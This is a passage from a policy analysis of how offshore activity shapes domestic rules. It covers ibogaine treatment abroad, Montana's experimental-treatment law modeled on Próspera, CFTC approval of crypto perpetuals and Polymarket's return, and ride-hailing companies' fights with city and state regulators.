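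Treatment in Mexico probably helped bring about these decisions. Because ibogaine was illegal in the United States, almost anyone who could vouch for it to an American politician had taken it elsewhere. The Stanford study also depended on patients treated in Mexico, and it reached legislators, as a copy in a Kentucky committee's papers shows.

Other factors partly explain the order. Its text does not mention treatment abroad, but it cites more than 6,000 veteran suicides a year, which would have pushed officials toward new treatments anyway. Interest in psychedelics was already growing, with large trials of psilocybin and MDMA under way, and Oregon and Colorado had legalized psilocybin therapy. These trends could explain an order on psychedelics in general, but they do not easily explain why it singles out ibogaine, which has known heart risks and had hardly been tested in the United States.

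Veterans and their political allies, not the clinics, did most of the public persuading. Beond treated some veterans for free, which, whatever its motive, probably increased the number of veterans willing to speak in favor of the treatment.

They won mostly research and faster review, which makes ibogaine one of the better examples for people who see the route as a correction to the rules. Patients went abroad for a drug that American researchers had found very hard to study, some seemed to improve remarkably, and officials responded by funding tests. Frederick Barrett, who directs psychedelic research at Johns Hopkins University, told Perrone and Kim that objective research would help show whether ibogaine is better than other psychedelic therapies. The right-to-try provision is harder to defend on these grounds, because it could give patients the drug before anyone knows whether it is better.

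### Gene therapy and Montana

Próspera is a private city and special economic zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. It advertises itself to medical companies in *The World's Most Flexible Jurisdiction for Health & Biotech*. A company there can adopt the rules of a country such as Sweden or propose its own, and it takes out insurance instead of waiting for an agency's approval. Próspera claims this cuts the average cost of bringing a health product to market from $300 million to about $300,000.

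An insurer pays the claims when a treatment injures people, so it has good reason to care about safety. It has much less reason to care whether the treatment works, which is a large part of what the FDA's trials test.

Minicircle, a company based in Austin, Texas, set up a clinical site in Próspera in 2021. According to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology, it has a registered phase 1 trial of its gene therapy in Próspera and Austin that looks at cognitive and health benefits. Such a trial can catch common side effects, but it cannot show that a treatment slows aging, which might take decades to establish. Minicircle is better known for a customer, the anti-aging celebrity Bryan Johnson, who went to Próspera for gene therapy in 2024.

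Another company there, Unlimited Bio, began selling a gene therapy within six months of incorporating. Russia had approved the product in 2011 for poor circulation in the legs. Unlimited's chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Pharmaceutical Technology that most of its patients come from outside Honduras. He also said he did not believe the FDA or its European counterpart would approve such therapies on human data from Próspera. If he is right, these companies could not win approval at home with their Próspera results and would need a different regulator or a different law.

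Montana's first right-to-try act, from 2015, resembled those of other states. In 2023 the legislature passed SB 422, which dropped the requirement that patients be terminally ill. Próspera seems to have had little to do with the change. The sponsor, state senator Ken Bogner, says he had already started on a bill when the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, an advocacy group, put him in touch with people who helped draft it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*.

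The connection is much clearer for SB 535, which followed in 2025. Niklas Anzinger, who founded Infinita, an investment firm and longevity community in Próspera, told MIT Technology Review that he worked with a handful of biotech companies to draft the second bill after the 2023 law passed. The post *Montana Bucks the FDA, Establishes Biotech and Longevity Hub* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution reports that key backers saw Próspera as a model. Anzinger has since shifted his attention to the United States and now calls Montana "a better model" because it builds on existing rules.

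SB 535, the Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Related to Experimental Treatments* (2025), lets the state license "experimental treatment centers", which can set their own prices. Patients do not have to be sick, but they must have evaluated approved options, received a recommendation from their health care provider and given informed consent. A center must spend 2 percent of its net profits on free treatment for Montana residents or on a fund that helps pay for residents' health insurance.

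The law also allows clinics abroad, in principle, to supply safety evidence. Montana used to require that a drug had completed phase 1 and was in an ongoing FDA-approved trial. Under SB 535, a documented safety record from a "qualified medical institution" can replace the ongoing trial. The state's rules define such an institution as one that has safety evidence equivalent to a completed phase 1 trial and works under a regulator that meets international standards or demonstrates substantially equivalent ones. It is unclear whether Próspera's system of insurers would qualify as such a regulator.

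Some of the same people worked in both Honduras and Montana, so the link between host and home is easier to document here than for stem cells or ibogaine. They mainly brought a legal idea and a network of companies and investors from Honduras. There is little evidence that legislators relied on Minicircle's results, and it would be worrying if they had. Montana's own politics also mattered, since right-to-try already had support from both parties there. But SB 535 passed only narrowly, according to Lifespan.io's *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, so its supporters' drafting and lobbying may have made the difference.

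### How Montana's system works

The state's final rules took effect on 25 July 2026. Under the Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026), a center cannot offer treatments until it has a review board, which must approve its treatment protocols. The board needs at least five members with no financial or other interest in the center, including a Montana doctor, an ethicist and a researcher with expertise in clinical outcomes. Centers have five days to report a serious adverse event to the state. The board must publish totals for safety and treatment outcomes at least once a year.

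These totals will include patients who got worse as well as those who improved. But the rules do not require a comparison group, so the summaries should be much more useful for identifying common injuries than for judging whether a treatment works.

The department turned down several requests for stronger protection. It declined to set advertising standards or to require consent forms at a sixth-grade reading level. Centers must give patients the full text of the law that grants immunity from lawsuits, but they do not have to explain it in plain language. The department also refused to make centers coordinate with companies testing the same therapies in FDA trials.

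Infinita launched the first review board in July 2026 through an affiliated Montana company. Companies pay $12,500 to have a treatment reviewed, and the fees fund a flat payment to the board's members. Three of the five members are prominent in longevity research: Matt Kaeberlein, Felipe Sierra and Jamie Justice, who runs the XPrize Healthspan competition. The others are the oncologist James Burke and Jessica Flanigan, a bioethicist known for defending self-medication. Justice has said she will recuse herself from cases involving XPrize teams. This could soon apply to Unlimited Bio, which planned its next trial in Próspera as an entry in the competition.

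Anzinger stresses that the members decide independently of Infinita, but an organization that wants the program to grow still chooses them. Other groups may also set up boards, so companies could eventually seek out a lenient one.

By the end of July the board had two applications, for drugs to treat nerve damage and hearing loss. In September *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (MATR, 2026), an item on a Montana business-news site, reported the first approval. According to MIT Technology Review, the first clinic was likely to open around the end of 2026, so useful patient data are probably at least a year away.

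The FDA still influences who takes part in Montana's program. Thomas Joudinaud, who runs the French company Ceres Brain Therapeutics, considers the state's system suitable for his drug but does not plan to apply for now. He fears that a bad outcome there would damage the company's standing with the FDA, which controls access to the whole American market. Supporters of the program asked the FDA for assurance that it would not penalize companies for taking part, but the agency only restated the federal right-to-try law.

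### Whether to bring the treatments home

Kaeberlein has criticized both slow drug approval and what he calls the "Wild West" of longevity medicine. He sees Montana as a middle ground that offers review and data collection "rather than pushing patients toward medical tourism or unregulated clinics". He also likes the business model, because companies that can charge more than their costs have a reason to take part. Gizmodo quotes Dylan Livingston, who founded the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, as saying he would "rather be in Montana than Honduras" if he were a millionaire getting an experimental gene therapy.

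Good results in Honduras would support this argument for onshoring because Americans should have the same chance, and bad results would support it because they should have somewhere safer to go. But the argument does depend on how many more people would take the treatment once it was available at home. To use invented figures, suppose 1,000 Americans a year go abroad for a treatment that seriously harms 4 percent of them, or 40 people. If clinics at home halve the risk but attract 3,000 patients, the treatment seriously harms 60. Supervision that halves the risk reduces the total harm only if the number of patients less than doubles.

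The number could easily more than double in Montana. Stanley Kim's company, WinSanTor, applied to the board with its nerve-damage drug. His newsletter goes to around 15,000 patients, and he thinks many of them will be able to travel to the state. Kim says he will sell the drug at cost and hopes to collect data that speed up its approval. If the drug works, treating more people is a benefit that the calculation above leaves out. But it is still in phase 2 trials, so nobody knows yet whether it works.

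Gorski does not accept that Montana is a middle ground. He has argued for more than a decade that the real purpose of right-to-try is to weaken the FDA, and he sees Montana's version as a way for companies to profit by selling desperate people drugs that probably won't work. He concedes that the first board looks mostly unobjectionable, but he asks what would stop "quacks" from forming their own, and he is waiting to see what happens when a board first rejects an application. Before the rules existed, opponents in Montana had a similar fear that the founders of treatment centers would end up writing the standards themselves, westernmt.news reported.

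Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, questions whether any of this is needed, since expanded access already gives seriously ill patients a way to get experimental drugs. His objection is persuasive for those patients, although a company that can charge only its costs may choose not to offer the drug. The objection does not apply to healthy people who want to slow their aging, because expanded access excludes them. Próspera's gene-therapy companies went to Honduras to serve these customers.

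Anzinger hopes the states can "innovate before Washington catches up" and produce lessons for national reform. In June 2026, without waiting for Montana's data, Representative Andy Biggs and Senator Ron Johnson introduced bills to widen access to experimental treatments tailored to a single patient, according to *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026). The bills cover people with life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases who have no approved options left.

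Treatment abroad is part of the national argument too. *The FDA should grant Americans the right to try new cancer treatments*, an October 2026 column in The Alpena News, describes a 19-year-old from South Carolina who flies to London every few months for a cancer treatment that an American company developed. Her doctors credit it with clearing a brain tumor. Britain has a demanding drug regulator, so the FDA would have better reason to ask for the records behind her case than for those of a clinic in Próspera.

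## Crypto exchanges and prediction markets that grew offshore

A trader can reach a foreign exchange from a phone at home, while a patient who wants an unapproved gene therapy may have to fly to Honduras. A financial product can therefore become very large outside the rules of the country where many of its most likely customers live. Perpetual futures, a kind of contract popular with crypto traders, grew this way from 2016. Polymarket, a website where people bet on elections and other events, also grew this way. By the end of 2026, Americans could legally trade versions of both under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else).

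### How a perpetual future works

An ordinary futures contract has an expiry date, when its price meets the price of the underlying asset. A perpetual future never expires, so its price could drift away from the asset's. Regular "funding" payments between buyers and sellers pull it back toward the asset's price.

Suppose a trader who expects bitcoin to rise puts down a $1,000 deposit and buys a perpetual position worth $10,000. If bitcoin rises 5 percent, the trader gains $500, or half the deposit. A 10 percent fall would wipe out the deposit, but the exchange would normally close the position a little before that.

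If heavy buying pushes the perpetual to $50,100 while bitcoin stays at $50,000, the exchange's formula might make buyers pay sellers 0.02 percent of their position every eight hours. This trader would pay $2 each time, or about $180 a month, which is 18 percent of the deposit. The payments discourage buying and encourage selling, which moves the price back toward $50,000. When the perpetual is cheaper than bitcoin, sellers pay buyers instead.

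The idea for perpetual contracts comes from the economist Robert Shiller's academic work in the early 1990s. Gibson Dunn's *Perpetual Contracts* (2026), a law firm's guide, dates their commercial success to 2016, when offshore exchanges began selling bitcoin perpetuals. Traders can use them to speculate or to protect themselves against price changes without having to replace expired contracts.

The risk comes mostly from borrowing. When prices fall suddenly, exchanges close many positions at once, which can push prices down further. In October 2025 they closed roughly $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions in about a day. If the losers' deposits and the exchange's insurance fund cannot cover the losses, some exchanges also close winning traders' positions.

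### Why Americans had to go abroad

The CFTC used to treat perpetuals as swaps, a type of derivative. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses How Digital-Asset Perpetual Contracts Came Onshore*, which summarizes a law firm's memorandum, retail customers in the United States generally may trade swaps only on a CFTC-registered exchange. The offshore platforms were not registered.

An American exchange could have offered perpetuals as swaps, but the cost put firms off. Any firm that deals in more than $8 billion of swaps in twelve months must register as a swap dealer, hold extra capital and file detailed reports. The threshold counts the full value of each position, not just the deposit, so a firm dealing in about $22 million a day would reach it. American exchanges instead sold futures with very distant expiry dates, some decades away.

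The CFTC also took action against offshore platforms that accepted American customers. BitMEX, which pioneered the crypto perpetual, agreed in 2021 to a $100 million penalty for serving Americans without the required registrations. Perpetuals were already a worldwide success by then, but that had not led the US to relax its rule.

### FTX's attempt to bring its system home

FTX, a Bahamas-based exchange and one of the largest offshore sellers of perpetuals, tried something close to the two-step route. In late 2021 its separate American business asked the CFTC to let it offer leveraged derivatives directly to customers, without the brokers who normally connect them to the clearinghouse and absorb some of the losses. FTX's software would monitor every account around the clock and close risky positions automatically, much as it did offshore. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, defended the plan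 before Congress in May 2022. CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchange, opposed it.

The CFTC was still considering the application when FTX collapsed that November, owing customers roughly $8 billion that it did not have. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Former colleagues testified at the trial that FTX had secretly exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned, from the automatic closures.

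FTX, an offshore exchange, advertised a safety system that did not apply to its most dangerous customer. Discovering this required inspecting the exchange's code and accounts, because its record of running smoothly could not have revealed it.

For about two years, the collapse strengthened the case for strict rules. FTX's American business withdrew its application. Bankman-Fried had supported a Senate bill to give the CFTC power over more of the crypto market, but it did not pass. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and other investments, sued Coinbase, the largest crypto exchange in America, and Binance, the largest in the world. Binance also pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay more than $4 billion.

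FTX's failure also gave an argument to people who wanted crypto trading onshore. The group owned a small derivatives exchange, LedgerX, that the CFTC supervised. LedgerX stayed solvent, and its customers' money was safe.

### How perpetuals returned

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and in April the CFTC asked for public comments on perpetuals. In August its staff issued an advisory explaining how foreign exchanges could register to serve Americans directly. The registration system already existed, but Caroline Pham, then acting chair, presented the advisory as a way back for American companies that earlier enforcement had driven abroad.

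Michael Selig became CFTC chair in December 2025 and promised to use the agency's tools to bring perpetuals onshore with appropriate safeguards. On 29 May 2026 the CFTC approved a bitcoin perpetual from Kalshi, an American exchange best known for prediction markets, and now classified the contract as a future. Kalshi had argued that a future must have payments whose value is set later but need not have an end date. The CFTC added that bitcoin trades constantly and in large volumes, so the funding formula has a reliable price to follow and manipulating that price would be expensive.

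The order covers bitcoin and other digital commodities with similarly active markets. Exchanges have to submit perpetuals on anything else, such as wheat or gold, for individual review.

On the same day, CFTC staff allowed Coinbase to offer its American customers perpetuals from Deribit, an exchange that Coinbase owns and Dubai regulates. The law firm Katten reports that the staff relied on the reasoning in the Kalshi order and also noted that Dubai's rules treat perpetuals as exchange-traded derivatives and do not call them swaps. The home regulator therefore included a host jurisdiction's rule in its written reasoning, which did not clearly happen with stem cells or ibogaine. The permission has nine conditions, including requirements that Coinbase keep full ownership of the companies involved, give customers access to Deribit's audited accounts and explain how Deribit handles defaults.

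Selig openly cited the trade's move abroad as a reason to regulate it at home. According to Katten, he said the old ambiguity had "predictably" forced perpetual trading offshore, and that CFTC oversight would now cover it "rather than pushing those risks offshore to unregulated venues".

The offshore trade is large. According to Gibson Dunn, the substantial majority of worldwide perpetual trading takes place on offshore exchanges run by companies. Other platforms run on blockchain software, such as Hyperliquid, which handled $314 billion of trading in November 2026, according to CoinLab's *Hyperliquid Policy Center files 2nd brief in CME-CFTC perps case* (2026).

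Such figures can far exceed the money traders deposit, because they count the full value of a position each time it changes hands. If the trader with the $1,000 deposit opens and closes a $10,000 position ten times in a month, that adds $200,000 to the volume. Large volumes show that people want the product, but not that customers do well out of it. One trader's gain on a perpetual is another's loss, so customers as a group lose money after the exchange's fees. Some may still get good value, as people do from insurance.

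Like the Florida legislators who worried about medical tourism, Selig needed only to point to business that had left the country. That makes the argument easy to use for any popular product, including a harmful one.

### The lawsuits and the CLARITY Act

CME sued the CFTC on 18 June 2026, arguing that perpetuals are swaps. Law360's *CME Group Sues CFTC Over Perpetual Contracts Approval* quotes the complaint's claim that the agency "overrode Congress's definition of the term 'swap'". CME has a commercial reason to object, since its bitcoin futures compete with perpetuals. But the CFTC's timing was awkward, because it had approved Kalshi's contract nearly three weeks before it and the SEC asked the public how they should interpret the definition of a swap. They made that request on the day CME sued.

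In early December the case was still undecided, with no date for a decision. The CFTC had asked the judge to rule in its favor without a trial. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, which Hyperliquid backs, filed a brief supporting the agency on 4 December. A CFTC victory would help establish the platform's product in American law, but would also let regulated American exchanges compete with Hyperliquid.

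The CFTC went further in November, when it allowed perpetuals on individual company stocks. An industry group backed by the exchange operator Cboe and others sued almost at once, according to Law360's *CFTC Sued As It Allows Single-Stock Perp Contracts Trading*. *Kalshi Stock Perpetuals Face Suit as Judge Doubts CFTC Authority* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a judge found the group would probably win its claim that the CFTC had no power to approve these contracts. The judge nevertheless refused to halt trading, so the contracts stayed available to Americans.

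The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, could have settled more of this by dividing oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with most of it going to the CFTC, the much smaller agency. The House passed a version in 2025. In September 2026 the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate, where Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

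NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that critics thought the crypto industry preferred the CFTC because it expected lighter scrutiny there. Industry executives denied this. Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase argued that tens of millions of Americans already owned crypto products without clear oversight, so even people who hate crypto should want a law.

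*Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the bill will expire on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Its supporters would then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

The approvals of May 2026 do not depend on the bill, but a statute would make them more secure. A court could overturn the Kalshi order. Coinbase's permission is even weaker because it comes from one division of the CFTC's staff, which can change or withdraw it.

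### Polymarket's return

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies roughly a 60 percent chance. Polymarket opened in New York in 2020. In January 2022 the CFTC ordered it to pay $1.4 million for running an unregistered derivatives market and to shut down the contracts that broke the law.

Polymarket continued to operate offshore and officially excluded Americans. Sweet (2026) reports in *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust*, an Associated Press article, that many Americans bypassed the restriction. Some of the company's offshore success may therefore have come from the customers it was supposed to exclude.

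The 2024 presidential election made Polymarket famous. People traded more than $3 billion of contracts on the winner, and shortly before the vote the prices gave Trump about a 60 percent chance while polls were nearly even. His victory was very weak evidence that the market was the better forecaster, though it improved the market's reputation. A 60 percent forecast gave that result only 1.2 times the probability that a 50 percent forecast did, so it would take many elections to tell which forecaster was better.

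A week after the election, FBI agents searched the home of Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, in an investigation into whether the company had been serving Americans. The Justice Department and the CFTC ended their investigations in July 2025 without bringing charges. That same month, Polymarket announced it was buying QCEX, a small exchange with a CFTC license, for $112 million, 80 times what it had paid in penalties. The CFTC approved an amended license in November, and the American platform opened at the end of the year.

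This return looks partly like ordinary compliance. Polymarket bought the kind of license it had lacked in 2022 and, as Sweet reports, hired former Justice Department and FBI officials and a chief compliance officer from the brokerage Robinhood. It says the American exchange is kept separate from the international one, which has faced criticism over alleged insider trading and bets on war. *Polymarket Says NFA Approved PM Derivatives as FCM* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an industry body approved an affiliate as a futures broker in November 2026, but that the affiliate still needed further approval from the CFTC before it could operate.

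Polymarket has also been in talks with the CFTC in 2026 about admitting Americans to its main platform. If the CFTC agreed, that would be a much clearer example of the two-step route, because Americans would get the offshore product itself instead of a separate version built to meet American rules.

Kalshi, which had stayed in the United States, won the most important legal change for election betting. It already had a CFTC license when it asked to offer contracts on which party would control Congress. The agency refused in 2023, and Kalshi sued. A federal judge ruled for the company in September 2024, and an appeals court let the contracts go ahead a month before the election. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025. Pollman and Barry expected companies of this kind to do better in politics than in court, but Kalshi won in court first, while the Biden administration was still fighting it.

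### What else could explain the change

The change of administration explains the timing better than anything that happened offshore. Perpetuals had thrived abroad for nearly a decade before the CFTC began to reconsider them, three months after Trump's inauguration. The SEC changed direction too. NPR describes the SEC's approach to crypto under President Biden as aggressive, and the agency's chair under Trump, Paul Atkins, is a former adviser to the industry.

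The industry had also spent heavily on the 2024 elections through Fairshake, a campaign group funded mainly by Coinbase, the crypto company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on congressional races. About $40 million of that went toward defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator skeptical of crypto, who lost his seat. At the start of 2026 Fairshake had more than $190 million. AI companies have since backed similar campaign groups.

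This money probably made many politicians more careful about opposing crypto. But it was spent on races for Congress, which did not pass the CLARITY Act, and the CFTC approved perpetuals on its own. Also, Fairshake's largest donors were American companies, so their spending was not simply offshore profits being used to influence American politics.

Polymarket has a more direct political connection. 1789 Capital, an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, was reportedly leading a $1 billion investment that would value the company at $21 billion (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Raising $1bn at a $21bn Valuation*). Trump Jr. has also advised both Polymarket and Kalshi. These ties give critics good reason to question the government's independence, but do not prove that any decision changed because of them.

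The CFTC has five seats, and no party may hold more than three, but Selig was the only member when the agency approved Kalshi's perpetual. No colleague could vote against the order or publish a dissent. The effort to change the rules succeeded at the CFTC, where one sympathetic official could act alone, but failed in the Senate, where the CLARITY Act needed 60 votes to move forward.

Offshore trading still mattered. Perpetuals were little more than an academic proposal for over twenty years, until unregistered exchanges showed that people would trade them heavily and that funding payments could keep their prices close to the asset's. Without that history, Kalshi might have had nothing to copy, and Selig could not have talked about bringing an offshore market to the United States. Most plausibly, the election brought in officials who wanted to use the product and the argument that the offshore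 exchanges had supplied.

CME's lawsuit may produce more evidence. A judge has ruled that the CFTC must give the court its records discussing the Kalshi approval, according to Law360's *CFTC Can't Withhold Records In Chicago Exchange's Perps Suit*. Those records could show how much weight the agency gave to offshore trading.

### Supervision or surrender

Supporters of the approvals believe they bring a dangerous activity under supervision. An American who trades Kalshi's perpetual uses an exchange that must watch for manipulation and a clearinghouse that guarantees the contracts. Someone who sneaks onto an offshore platform may have neither protection, and that can matter a great deal, as it did for FTX's customers. The old rule kept American regulators from setting the terms for perpetuals, even though the contracts existed offshore and some Americans traded them anyway.

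Critics can answer that the CFTC brought the product onshore by putting it in a category with fewer requirements. Dealers no longer have to count approved perpetuals toward the $8 billion threshold. Customers also have less protection if a broker fails than they would if the same contracts were cleared swaps.

Suppose ten customers of one broker each deposit $100,000, and one of them loses $400,000. That customer's deposit covers the first $100,000. If the broker then fails and cannot pay any of the remaining $300,000, the futures rules can spread the loss across the other nine customers, who would each lose a third of their deposits. The rules for cleared swaps, which regulators adopted to remove this danger, prevent the clearinghouse from using those nine customers' money to cover the loss.

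The CFTC penalized BitMEX for offering Americans a perpetual without registering, and five years later it cited the size of the offshore market as a reason to let Americans trade perpetuals. Companies in other industries could reasonably conclude that a penalty is worth risking if the business grows large enough. BitMEX's own experience is weak support for that conclusion, though, since it paid $100 million and the first approval went to Kalshi.

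Supporters compare the new rules with trading on an offshore platform, and the rules are probably an improvement for people who would have traded offshore anyway. Critics compare them with what American law would have required if the CFTC had kept calling perpetuals swaps, and by that standard customers have lost a protection.

As with Montana's clinics, much depends on how many new customers the approvals attract. The CFTC could ask exchanges to find out how many of their customers used to trade abroad. Polymarket, at least, is clearly seeking new users. It has hired social media influencers to promote it on TikTok and signed a partnership with Major League Baseball.

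## Ride-hailing: one city's service as an argument against another's rules

Ride-hailing only partly fits the two-step route. Uber and Lyft, whose apps connect passengers with people driving their own cars, often launched in the city whose rules they wanted to change, breaking those rules. The outside location was usually another city or state where the service already ran, and people from the stricter city could easily visit and try it.

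### Miami gave way and Austin did not

Miami-Dade County had some of the toughest rules for hired cars in the United States. Passengers who wanted one other than a taxi had to book at least an hour ahead and pay a minimum fare of more than three times the hourly taxi rate. Uber launched there anyway and signed up more than 10,000 drivers, according to the law professor Michael Kang in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*. Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million in fines in the county, according to Hughes in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, a total that works out to less than $400 for each of Uber's drivers.

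In January 2016 Uber said that a bill in Miami-Dade County would make it impossible to continue operating there. It emailed its customers to warn them that it might leave and to ask them to write to their commissioners. The threat was believable because Uber had temporarily left neighboring Broward County in a similar dispute, which showed what Miami could lose. The bill's sponsor withdrew it within days, and a bill that Uber supported won a preliminary vote by 10 to 2.

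Austin wanted drivers to pass a fingerprint-based criminal background check, and Uber and Lyft campaigned against it. They ran television advertisements with the line "Don't take Uber away", and Uber offered a horse-drawn carriage in its app to mock what it called "19th century regulations". In 2016 the city's voters backed the rules by 56 to 44 percent, and both companies left.

Surveys found that most Austin residents had little trouble without Uber and Lyft. About three-quarters commuted by car, and a few other companies agreed to follow the city's rules and filled the gap. Their arrival was good evidence against the claim that a fingerprint rule would leave Austin without rides, but it did not show whether the checks made passengers safer.

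Uber and Lyft kept operating elsewhere in Texas, and in 2017 the state legislature passed a law that overrode Austin's rules. The law did not require fingerprint checks, as Mobility Lab, a transportation research group, points out. The companies returned to Austin.

The ride-hailing companies failed to persuade the people who lived under Austin's rule, so they turned to the state legislature, which could override it, and won there. Federal pre-emption of state AI laws would repeat that move one level up. Service in the rest of Texas probably helped the companies, because most legislators represented people outside Austin, many of whom could already use the apps. But the usual argument for a state law was that companies could not cope with a "patchwork" of local ones, which does not depend on good results in Dallas or anywhere else.

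### From city halls to state capitols

Texas also had many other states' laws to copy. Xconomy's *Battle to Regulate Uber, Lyft Moves From City Halls to State Capitols* listed only three states that passed ride-hailing laws in 2014. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2017) counted 43 states and the District of Columbia with such laws as of 1 March 2017. Another count, in OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation*, found 45 states whose laws went beyond insurance, and 42 of those states pre-empted local rules.

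The National Employment Law Project's *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report from a workers' advocacy group, describes ride-hailing companies, and Uber in particular, deliberately creating a political crisis in a city and then pushing the state to solve it in the places it studied. The report suggests that the companies' complaint about a "patchwork" of local rules was partly a pretext. State legislators, unlike cities, could also change the law on whether drivers count as employees, which affects drivers' right to a minimum wage, unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries.

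Supporters of pre-emption can reply that cities were protecting taxi companies from competition. According to Kang, city limits on the number of cabs came to benefit taxi operators, arguably at passengers' expense.

The price of a taxi medallion, the permit many cities require for each cab, is good evidence of that protection. New York limited the number of medallions, and in 2013 one could cost more than $1 million. An investor who wanted a 5 percent return on that price would need $50,000 a year from the cab, or about $137 a day, after paying for the car, fuel and driver. Passengers and drivers ultimately paid for that return. By 2016, with Uber and Lyft competing for the same passengers, the price of a medallion had fallen below $200,000.

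This is a strong argument for overriding limits on the number of cars, but fingerprint checks are a different kind of rule. Kang cites a 2018 study of Uber's politics in the United States by Collier, Dubal and Carter, who observed that the company accepted some safety and consumer-protection rules while successfully resisting controls on prices and market entry. Austin does not fit that pattern, because the companies fought a safety rule there, lost, and had the state remove it.

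### Comparing cities and states

Austin's voters were also unusual in resisting the ride-hailing companies. Tzur (2019) found in *Uber Über regulation?* that regulators approved the companies in 31 of the 40 largest American cities. Officials rarely enforced the rules harshly, even while the companies were operating illegally.

This is surprising, because small, organized industries often do better in politics than large, scattered groups of customers. A medallion owner who could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars had much more reason to attend a hearing about Uber than a passenger who saved $5 a ride. Tzur found that established interest groups did limit acceptance somewhat, but the companies largely overcame the problem by organizing passengers themselves, at little cost.

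The approval rate may overstate the companies' power, though. Some officials probably approved a popular service without much pressure, and a city can approve a company while imposing conditions the company dislikes.

Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, found that states with greater regulatory freedom, meaning lighter regulation in general, were quicker to legalize ride-hailing after companies began operating there, often illegally. They used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that a state without a law legalizing the service will pass one in the next period. The method can include states that still had no such law when the study ended.

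Pressure from the companies therefore seems to have worked fastest where legislators already favored light regulation, much as offshore crypto trading had the most influence once a sympathetic official ran the CFTC. *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, a study of bans in American cities from 2011 to 2015, found that the degree of political competition also helped explain which cities banned the service.

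It is harder to measure how much one city's experience influenced another. Neighboring places often have similar politics, and the companies entered many of them at about the same time, so two cities may make similar changes to their rules without either copying the other. Cities can also copy strict rules. The NYU Rudin Center, which studies transportation, reports that Mexico City used existing data-reporting rules for companies in New York, Toronto, Chicago and Melbourne as a guide for its own.

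Extensive experience in other cities did not settle whether ride-hailing was safe. Governments count traffic deaths, and the companies reached different cities at different times, so researchers can compare cities that had the service with cities that did not yet have it. *The Cost of Convenience* did this and found that ride-hailing increased traffic deaths. Other economists have found that it reduced them, partly because drunk people took a ride instead of driving. A city council looking to other cities for evidence could have found a serious study to support either side.

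### UberPop in the Netherlands

Uber tried to bring an American legal category to the Netherlands along with its service. *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy* (Pelzer, Frenken and Boon, 2019) examines why the campaign failed.

Dutch taxi law required drivers to pass an exam and use a car with a blue license plate and an on-board computer that recorded routes and working hours. Uber had offered a service with licensed drivers since late 2012. In July 2014 it launched UberPop in Amsterdam, a cheaper service that let people without a taxi license drive passengers in their own cars.

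Two months later, Uber invited members of parliament to breakfast to hear about a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Accenture. It also sent the transport ministry a legal template taken directly from the United States, where many states had created a separate category for ride-hailing companies and exempted them from taxi rules. More than 16,000 people signed Uber's petition to legalize UberPop.

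In December 2014 a court confirmed that the service was illegal. Uber kept it running and paid its drivers' fines, although the drivers still risked a criminal record. Some licensed taxi drivers chased and threatened them. In March 2015 Uber's Amsterdam headquarters was raided.

Two months after the raid, the government announced that taxis would no longer need meters or printed receipts, but it still required blue plates and on-board computers. UberPop could not work under those rules. In September Uber announced UberX, a cheaper service that complied with them, and in November it said it was ending UberPop. Parliament had also voted to allow experiments in cities, probably because of Uber's lobbying, but by February 2019 no city had set one up with UberPop.

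Pelzer and colleagues collected 322 newspaper articles and interviewed officials, taxi representatives, journalists and the junior minister who had been in charge of taxi policy. Uber did not give them an interview, so they relied on its public statements for the company's account.

They put much of the blame on Uber's decision to keep breaking the law while it lobbied. The ministry refused to treat the company as a partner in writing new rules as long as UberPop was running. Suspending the service after the court ruling might have given Uber a place in the negotiations. Instead, the debate was mostly about whether UberPop was legal, and Uber's claims that it would reduce traffic and car ownership got little attention.

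The ministry also had its own reasons to keep the on-board computer. It had recently spent large sums subsidizing the devices, at a time when critics were attacking the government over other failed technology projects. Licensed drivers also wanted to keep the devices because they made it harder for newcomers to enter the business.

American experience was a poor guide to Amsterdam because so many people in Amsterdam cycle or use public transit. Since the taxi law was already national, Uber could not appeal to a higher legislature as it did in Texas. A single case cannot show which of these obstacles mattered most. The Dutch result was not a fluke, since Pelzer and colleagues mention other European countries where UberPop failed after similar campaigns.

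### Whether breaking a rule is a fair way to change it

Hughes argues that in a democracy, companies should presume it is wrong to undermine a rule by breaking it. He reasons that a company expects other people to leave its money and buildings alone because they legally belong to it. But the law also sets the terms on which businesses compete. If one bar makes extra money by selling drinks to underage customers, it takes unfair advantage of bars that obey the law. Its owner cannot consistently demand respect for the bar's legal rights while ignoring the other bars' rights.

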